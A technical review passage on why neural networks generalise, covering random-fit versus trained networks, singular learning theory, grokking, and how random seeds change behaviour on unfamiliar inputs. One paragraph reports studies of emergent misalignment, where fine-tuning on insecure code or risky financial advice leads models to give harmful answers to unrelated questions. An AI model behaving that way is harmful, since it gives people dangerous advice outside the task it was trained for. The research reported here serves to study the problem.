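If a randomly drawn network labeled images by coin flip, it would fit 16 two-class images with probability 1/65,536, and finding 2,000 networks that fit would take about 130 million draws. Finding a single fit would take about 4 billion draws for 32 images and about 10³⁰ for 100. Real networks' bias toward simple functions makes a fit more likely, but not enough to make this kind of sampling practical on large training sets. For 10,000 digits in two groups, Valle Pérez and colleagues' estimate of the chance of a random fit is about 10⁻⁶²⁰.

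All direct tests of the volume hypothesis therefore use a few dozen examples and two classes. The theorems that favour random fits need far more data, thousands of examples for the 11,301-parameter classifier and its small teacher. A 13-point gap at 16 images is evidence against the claim that random fits are always as good as trained ones, but the gap could close at ordinary sample sizes, where nobody can find a fit by guessing parameters at random.

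### Width and depth in matrix factorisation

Mathematical analysis can cover cases that random sampling can't. Alexander and colleagues proved that, in matrix factorisation, the predictions of randomly sampled solutions that fit the training data become no better than chance as the width grows, while greater depth can make them nearly perfect.

The width theorem covers activations with σ(−z) = −σ(z), such as tanh or no activation. With Gaussian weights, the advantage of random fits over networks drawn without regard to the data shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k, where k is the width. The proof treats each column of the learned matrix as a network's output on an input with a single nonzero entry. These inputs are perpendicular, and with these activations a very wide random network gives independent outputs on perpendicular inputs.

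This also suggests why the result may not carry over to images. Two pictures of the digit 7 are far from perpendicular, so a wide random network tends to give them similar outputs, and fitting one constrains the output on the other. That correlation makes the Gaussian process of Mingard and colleagues a useful predictor.

Alexander and colleagues combine their theorem with an earlier one by Soltanolkotabi and colleagues, for two-layer linear factorisations, to show that gradient descent succeeds where guessing fails. They also tested this in experiments on 5 × 5 matrices of rank 1 with 15 measurements. Gradient descent recovered the matrix well at every width, while guess and check got worse as width increased, until it did no better than a random draw that ignored the data. The same pattern appeared with a leaky ReLU activation, which the theorem does not cover, although gradient descent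 also did less well there.

In this comparison, however, the two methods draw random weights of very different sizes. The theorem for gradient descent requires the starting weights to have variance at most of order k^(−27/2), or about 10⁻²⁷ at width 100, while guess and check draws weights of ordinary size. If guess and check used a variance that small, at a fixed width, nearly all its fits would have close to the smallest possible sum of squared weights. In a two-layer factorisation, those fits have close to the smallest nuclear norm and tend to have low rank. Part of the advantage of gradient descent may therefore come from small weights, which a prior could also favour.

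The positive theorems on random fits do not contradict the width result, because they make different assumptions.

| Result | Model | Number of examples | Required fit | Random fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander and colleagues, width | Matrix factorisation, odd activation | Fixed while the width grows | Within a fixed tolerance | No better than chance |
| *Deep lifts* | ReLU network with bounded weights | Must grow with the student's width | Within a fixed tolerance | Small error if a small teacher exists |
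| Yoshida and colleagues | Smooth analytic network | Above a threshold set by dimensions | Exact | Zero error |

The difference between these results comes mostly from the number of examples. With a fixed sample, the error bound in *Deep lifts* grows in proportion to the student's width and eventually exceeds 1, so it is consistent with the failure that Alexander and colleagues prove. For 5 × 5 matrices and a width of at least 8, the threshold of Yoshida and colleagues is 26 measurements. The experiments used 15, which leaves ten of the matrix's 25 degrees of freedom undetermined.

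The depth theorem makes stronger assumptions, including a linear activation and a true matrix of rank 1. Depth helps here because it adds a bias towards products of rank 1, which matches the true matrix. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, deeper networks produced more complicated functions than the task needed, and the random fits got worse. Alexander and colleagues suspect that confounding factors also contributed to this result.

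### Noise that pulls training towards singular points

The degeneracy view depends on training following the posterior, which needs justification. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) gives the condition under which it would. If the gradient noise had the same strength everywhere and in every direction, SGD would be a form of Langevin dynamics, which, at the right noise level, visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability in the long run. Training stops long before such a process reaches those proportions, so the result also depends on the path training takes.

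Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studies this for very small step sizes. The parameters X follow

dX = −β∇V(X) dt + √2 dB,

where V is the training loss with a minimum of zero, B is random noise of equal strength in every direction, and β is one over the step size. When β is large, the gradient holds the parameters close to the set where V = 0, and the noise moves them along it.

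The loss V = x₁⁴x₂² is zero on two lines that cross at the origin. Near the line x₁ = 0, it grows like the fourth power of the distance, so λ is ¼. Near the line x₂ = 0, away from the origin, it grows like the square of the distance, so λ is ½.

Suppose training starts on the line x₂ = 0, at x₁ = 1. The noise pushes x₂ off zero and the gradient pulls it back, which leaves x₂ with a spread of 1/(x₁²√(2β)). Halving x₁ makes this spread four times as wide. A random motion spends more time where it has more room, so x₁ drifts towards zero, at a speed of 2/x₁ that grows without limit near the origin. In Larsson's limit, the average time to reach the origin from x₁ = 1 is ½, which corresponds to ½η⁻² steps of size η, or 5,000 steps if η = 0.01.

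From there the parameters move along the line x₁ = 0 and never return to the other line. They have reached the part with the smaller λ, which the posterior also favours. The label-noise theorems do not cover crossings like this one.

The parameters are trapped permanently only in the limit. With β = 10,000, at distance 1 from the origin, the region around x₁ = 0 has about ten times the volume of the region around x₂ = 0, and this ratio grows only like β^(1/4). At realistic step sizes, the parameters could often return.

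The pull doesn't have to change any predictions either. If f(x) = abx is trained on data with y = 0, the loss is proportional to a²b², and the parameters drift along an axis to the origin and stay there. The function f is zero at every point along the way.

Larsson lists several gaps between this result and real training:

- The proof does not establish that the random motion converges to the limit described. It shows convergence of a related quantity, the Dirichlet form, which summarises how a random process spreads, and it does so separately for each part of the zero set. Joining the parts into one path remains heuristic.
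- The noise must have the same strength everywhere and in all directions, unlike the noise of SGD.
- The loss must be analytic, which excludes ReLU networks.
- The result concerns the training loss on a fixed dataset as the step size shrinks. Watanabe's theorems concern the population loss as the dataset grows.

The last gap is the most serious for generalisation. At any exact fit where the Jacobian on the n training examples has rank n, the squared training loss has λ = n/2, whichever function the network computes. For example, if f(x) = abx + cx² is trained on the single example x = 1, y = 1, the functions x and x² both fit exactly and both have λ = ½. A bias towards smaller λ on the training loss therefore cannot separate good fits from bad ones unless the good ones are at points where the rank is below n.

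### Grokking as a move between basins

Grokking is a natural test of whether training moves towards smaller λ, because the network generalises long after it fits the training data. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 squared units to add numbers modulo 53, using 100 random seeds. After the networks memorised the training pairs, the estimated λ rose to a peak and then fell, while validation accuracy climbed sharply and training accuracy barely changed. The λ estimates use only training data, so they do not simply restate validation accuracy.

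The trace of the Hessian, a measure of sharpness, followed the same curve as λ until the networks generalised, and then rose while λ kept falling. This divergence between sharpness and degeneracy favours λ as the better description of the late stage.

The study's formulas support this account less well than its measurements do. For a memorising network with a frozen hidden layer, λ lies between about 2,800 and 27,100. For the generalising solution, the formula gives a larger value, ½ × 1,024 × 158, or about 80,900. The two results are not comparable, since the first ignores every direction in the hidden layer. The second is only a rough guide, because it counts 161,792 independent directions when the whole task has only 53³ = 148,877 output values to constrain them. The study presents it as a generic reference value that trained networks may fall below.

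Gradient descent stops at memorisation first, because the output layer can fit the labels using nearly random hidden features long before those features change. A Bayesian learner with enough data would not stop there, since at equal training loss the posterior favours the smaller λ. The study therefore treats which solution the posterior favours and how long training takes to reach it as separate questions. Even the final agreement with the posterior could have come from the small weight decay used in training, which keeps simplifying a network after it fits the labels.

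A stronger test is to change λ and see how training changes. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) trained small transformers to recognise correctly nested brackets. A simpler rule, counting opening and closing brackets, classifies the training data equally well. They estimated how each training example affects λ at the two solutions, then added examples chosen to raise λ at one of them.

On the original data, 100 networks averaged 0.31 on sequences where the two rules give different answers, with 1 meaning the nesting rule and 0 the counting rule. Adding examples that raised λ for nesting brought the average down to 0.004, and all 100 networks learned to count. Adding examples meant to raise λ for counting instead lowered it for both rules, but more for nesting. The average score rose to 0.50, as expected from the new gap between the two values of λ.

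Both shifts are consistent with a preference for smaller λ, although the second intervention did not work as designed. The added examples also change the gradients throughout training, so they could make one rule easier to learn for reasons unrelated to the posterior. Wang and Murfet call the match between SGD and the posterior a hypothesis rather than a theorem.

### Levine's opposing staircases

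Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, poses the relation between training stages and Bayesian complexity as an open problem, starting with deep linear networks because both sides are explicit there. From small, balanced weights, each component of the target grows from near zero to its final size s according to

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a),

where a is the learned size and τ sets the speed. As in matrix factorisation, larger components grow first, so the loss falls like a staircase, with a plateau before each new component. Levine asks whether a suitable version of λ climbs a matching staircase as the loss descends.

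λ is hard to define on a plateau because each plateau lies near a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but some directions still lead downhill. The volume that defines λ includes nearby settings with lower loss, so it doesn't shrink to zero as ε shrinks. Levine suggests one candidate definition that counts only settings whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below.

The smallest case suggests that this candidate will not work. For f(x) = abx with true slope 1, the saddle is at (0, 0), where the loss is ½. The loss is within ε of ½ when |ab| is at most about ε, and the area of that region shrinks like ε log(1/ε), so the exponent is 1. At the minimum it is ½, so the exponent falls as the loss falls. In larger networks the exponent is at most 1 at every saddle, because the settings with exactly the saddle's loss form a surface with one dimension fewer than the whole space. But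 a fully trained linear network with ten inputs, ten hidden neurons and ten components has λ = 50, so the exponent could not rise one step per component, and we need a different definition.

### What would decide the question

The most useful experiment would compare trained networks with true posterior samples at thousands of examples, where finding a fit by guessing weights at random is impossible. Researchers could draw a teacher network's weights from the prior, using the student's architecture, and label the data with it, which makes the teacher an exact posterior sample. A sampler started at the teacher begins with too little test error, and one started elsewhere usually begins with too much, so when the two agree, their shared error is that of a typical posterior sample. Researchers could then train students to the same loss with different widths, optimisers and starting scales, and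 compare their test error with this value.

If the trained networks matched the samplers across these changes, the volume view would explain most of their generalisation on such tasks. If the gap between them grew with network width, as in Peleg and Hein's tests, that would favour the algorithm view. Functions from random teachers may be less structured than real data, so a match would still need checking on images or text.

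A decisive theoretical result would extend Larsson's analysis to SGD's actual noise, prove that the motion converges, and compare where it ends with the posterior for the same dataset. If gradient descent did reliably better or worse than a random fit on some nonlinear network with more data than the random-fit theorems require, that would refute the volume view in the regime where its theorems apply.

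## Whether networks with equal loss behave alike on new kinds of input

The usual guarantees of learning theory cover new examples from the same source as the training data. Networks in use also receive inputs that this source rarely or never produces, such as images from a different camera or speakers with an unfamiliar accent. Settings that agree on everything the source produces (distribution-level multiplicity) can still differ on these inputs. Some results suggest that networks with equal loss are interchangeable even on new kinds of input, and others suggest that the loss does not determine important behaviour. The studies that match ordinary test performance most closely support the second view, although larger models and more varied data reduce the differences.

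### How a random seed can decide a prediction

Suppose we train f(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ on data in which x₁, x₂ and y are always equal. Every pair of weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 is optimal. The two weights always have the same gradient, so gradient descent never changes w₁ − w₂. If w₁ − w₂ starts at d, training ends at w₁ = (1 + d)/2 and w₂ = (1 − d)/2, and the model predicts (1 + d)/2 for the new input (1, 0).

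The random seed, which fixes a run's random choices, determines the starting weights and therefore d. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 1, the predictions for (1, 0) have a standard deviation of about 0.7 across seeds. If they have a standard deviation of 0.01, every run predicts almost exactly ½. Runs can therefore agree on a new kind of input even though the data do not determine the answer. They can also agree on a wrong answer. If y depends only on x₁, the correct prediction is 1, so the runs that predict ½ are all wrong.

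Real datasets often contain a few examples that distinguish the correct weights from the others, but these hardly affect the average loss. If one training example in 10,000 is (1, 0) with label 1, the weights (0, 1) predict 0 for it, yet their average loss is only 0.00005 higher than that of the correct weights (1, 0).

### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They distinguish this from cases where a misleading cue helps predict the training labels, as when a classifier of skin lesions learned to rely on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious ones. In such cases every run should learn to rely on the same cue, but in an underspecified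 procedure the cues a predictor relies on depend on the random seed.

Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on ImageNet with different random seeds. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and accuracy on ordinary images did not predict which copies did best on the pixelated ones. On average, two copies gave different labels to 16% of the ordinary test images and to 51% of the images in ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied settings. The seed explains only a small part of the failure on pixelated images, since every copy lost more than 50 points of accuracy.

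In the language experiment, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT, a model with 340 million parameters, from five random seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times to work out which person a pronoun refers to. All 100 models had test accuracies between 96.0% and 96.5%. The researchers then tested the models on sentences in which the grammar determines the answer but a stereotype about a profession could interfere. They measured how closely each model's preferences followed the actual share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and had almost no relation to test accuracy. A model could therefore do the task well without a strong stereotype, but test accuracy could not be used to tell which models had one.

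### Language models trained with different seeds

The random seed has little effect on average scores on familiar kinds of text. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three training runs of a three-billion-parameter model averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of standard tests. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared ten seeds at each of five smaller model sizes and found that language modelling was largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions.

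Averages can hide differences in individual predictions. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares five of those seeds at each model size, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, by measuring the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their next-token predictions. Runs moved apart when they began to use context, even though their loss kept falling. The larger models then slowly converged again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. On rare tokens, runs were further apart at the end of training than before it began. This fits the two-input example, because rare cases contribute little to the loss.

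Speech recognition provides a clear recent case of underspecification. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a system built around a two-billion-parameter language model on 460 hours of clean recordings. They used six seeds and started every run from identical weights. On held-out recordings of the same kind, the word error rate varied by only 0.04 percentage points across seeds. On Common Voice, a different speech collection, it varied by 8.57 points, and the seed with the lowest error on the held-out recordings had the highest error on Common Voice. With an eight-billion-parameter model and three seeds, the error rate varied by 0.06 points on the held-out recordings and 2.66 points on Common Voice.

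The seed also changed how fairly the system treated different groups of speakers. The error rate for Black speakers, the worst-served group, varied by 4.68 points across seeds. Ginjala and colleagues then switched off dropout, which randomly disables neurons during training, and most of the variation in fairness measures remained. The main cause is therefore probably the order of the training examples. Training on 960 hours of more varied speech reduced the seed's effect on these measures but did not remove it.

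A network may learn a skill with one random seed and not with another. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers with hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed, and larger models succeeded more often. The researchers did not match the runs for training loss, so part of the split could come from differences in how well each run learned the original task.

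Safety researchers care about this question because of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models with two seeds each and compared them with controls trained on secure code. Two models became significantly more harmful than their controls with both seeds, and three with only one. Part of this inconsistency comes from the significance threshold. On a ten-point scale, Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.99 points worse than its control with one seed and 2.06 points worse with the other, but only the larger gap was significant.

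Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, give the best evidence that models with equal loss behave alike on new kinds of input. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules, and looked for a run that had lower training loss than another but behaved clearly better on unrelated questions. The largest such difference shrank as they added more questions, so they found no such run. They varied the schedule instead of the seed, and every run began from the same pretrained model, so the result is only weak evidence about models pretrained separately.

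The seed can also affect some behaviours and not others. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek, using three seeds. Accuracy varied more between seeds than with any change to the data or training recipe, but all three models reasoned entirely in Greek and at similar length.

### Predictive multiplicity

Equally good models can disagree on ordinary inputs too. Leo Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect" for the existence of many equally accurate models, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set contains every model whose loss is within a chosen tolerance of the best. Predictive multiplicity means that models in this set give different predictions for the same input. One standard measure, ambiguity, is the share of inputs on which at least two of the models disagree.

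Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, measured how often such networks disagree on medical images. For each of 20 combinations of dataset and architecture, they trained 50 copies that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. The share of images with conflicting predictions ranged from 1.2% for one set of blood-cell classifiers to 50% for one set of breast-ultrasound classifiers, so a patient's diagnosis could depend on the random starting weights.

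Two things inflate the higher figure. First, the copies were not necessarily equally accurate. Statistical tests could not distinguish the accuracies of nearly all of them, but in one ultrasound setting the accuracies differed by up to 16%. Second, ambiguity rises with the number of models. If each of 50 models independently departs from the usual answer on 5% of inputs, any two disagree on about 10% of inputs, but at least one departs from the usual answer on 92%.

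More accurate models tend to disagree less because they make fewer errors. Using a larger network raised accuracy on the ultrasound images from 84.7% to 89.1%, and the share of images on which all copies agreed rose by 12.8 percentage points. Where the larger network was no more accurate, agreement hardly changed.

The size of a Rashomon set is a poor indicator of how much its members differ. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained 100 networks at a time, varying one source of randomness. Varying the starting weights often left fewer networks within the tolerance than varying the data order or dropout, but those networks disagreed more. Even networks that gave the same answer often relied on different input features.

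### Representations and explanations

Like outputs on familiar data, a network's internal activity may be an unreliable guide to its behaviour on new inputs, because networks that compute the same function can have different internal activity. For networks with one hidden layer, Theiss and colleagues show that the function-preserving changes they consider add, duplicate or rescale hidden neurons.

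Suppose one hidden neuron responds to two inputs with 1 and 0, and another responds with 0 and 1. The two activity patterns are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity is 0. Adding a third neuron that responds with 3 to both inputs but has an outgoing weight of zero leaves the network's function unchanged and raises the similarity to 0.9. Theiss and colleagues also find networks that compute different functions but have highly similar activity patterns.

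They prove that choosing the parameters with the smallest norm can remove this ambiguity under certain conditions. In the example, the third neuron's incoming weights would shrink to zero, since they only add to the norm. Splitting a ReLU neuron into two copies would not change the similarities, because at the smallest norm the copies' contributions add up to the original neuron's. Ordinary training does not guarantee the smallest norm, although weight decay pushes towards it.

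A network can also have more than one explanation of how it works. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, listed all the candidate explanations for small networks that compute logical functions. Several subnetworks could reproduce a network's behaviour, one subnetwork could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the same network's activity. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network.

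The last layer of a language model is more tightly constrained. Roeder and colleagues proved that, under stated conditions, two models with the same output probabilities have last-layer representations that differ only by a linear map. Their models turn the input x into a list of k numbers f(x), give each possible output y its own list g(y), and apply softmax to the products f(x)·g(y). Language models have this form, with tokens as the outputs. The proof has two steps:

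1. Subtract the log probability of one reference token y₀ from that of another token y. The normalising term in softmax cancels, which leaves f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)). If two models give the same probabilities, this number is the same in both.
2. Repeat this for k tokens. The results form the equation Lf(x) = L′f′(x), where the rows of L and L′ are the differences between token lists in each model. If L has an inverse, f(x) = L⁻¹L′f′(x), and the matrix L⁻¹L′ is the same for every input.

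Theiss and colleagues' result does not contradict this. A neuron with zero outgoing weights gives L a column of zeros, so L has no inverse. A network with one output also gives only one equation per input, while a language model has an output for each of tens of thousands of tokens.

The theorem is a limited guide to new inputs. It covers only the last layer, and a linear map can stretch some directions and so change which inputs look similar. It relates the two representations only on inputs where the models agree exactly; near agreement is not enough. For example, if one coordinate of g differs by at most 0.001 between tokens, a change of 10 in the matching coordinate of f(x) shifts the log odds between any two tokens by at most 0.01. Nielsen and colleagues proved in 2025 that a small Kullback–Leibler divergence between two such models does not guarantee similar representations.

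### Whether extrapolation needs identifiable parameters

Rowan (2026), in *From Inverse Problems to Neural Operators*, claims that data-driven models generalise only if their parameters are identifiable and their mathematical form matches the process that produced the data. Rowan studies models of physical systems and uses "generalise" to mean predicting accurately outside the region covered by the training inputs, so the claim does not conflict with the success of non-identifiable networks on ordinary test data.

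Requiring a model to have the true form is too strict even by Rowan's own definition, which allows a margin of error and a limited range of new inputs. If the data follow y = sin x for x between −0.1 and 0.1, a straight line has the wrong form, but its error at x = 0.2 is only about 0.001. In Rowan's experiments on a reaction–diffusion equation, the two methods that could represent the true equation extrapolated well and the two neural-network methods did not. However, a network that mapped inputs directly to outputs extrapolated better than one placed inside a differential equation, although the one inside the equation was closer to the true form.

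A model doesn't need identifiable parameters to predict correctly on new kinds of input if the different parameter settings all compute the same function. For example, f(x) = abx can be right for every x even though only the product ab is determined, not a and b themselves. Rowan mentions this case in a footnote but excludes it by assuming that different solutions give different predictions. Neural networks violate that assumption because their symmetries allow different parameter settings to give the same predictions.

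The claim is strongest for sample-level multiplicity, where different functions fit the same training data. The functions x and x² both fit the single example x = 1, y = 1, but they predict 10 and 100 at x = 10. Rowan trained ten networks from random starting weights on each of several training ranges, and the networks agreed within the range but diverged outside it. But a model can extrapolate correctly without being identifiable if the training algorithm happens to favour the true function. Given a single example, gradient descent on squared weights, started near zero, almost recovers a rule that depends only on x₂. That example is not enough to confirm that the rule is correct, which supports Rowan's more cautious statement that such a model does not generalise reliably.

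Under distribution-level multiplicity, whether settings with equal loss give the same prediction depends on the new input. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal and between −1 and 1 in training, every optimal setting of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ gives the same prediction for (100, 100), far outside the training range, but different settings can give different predictions for (1, 0), which is much closer. Even if the parameters are not unique, extrapolation can be guaranteed from the data alone, but only if all the functions that fit nearly agree on the new inputs of interest.
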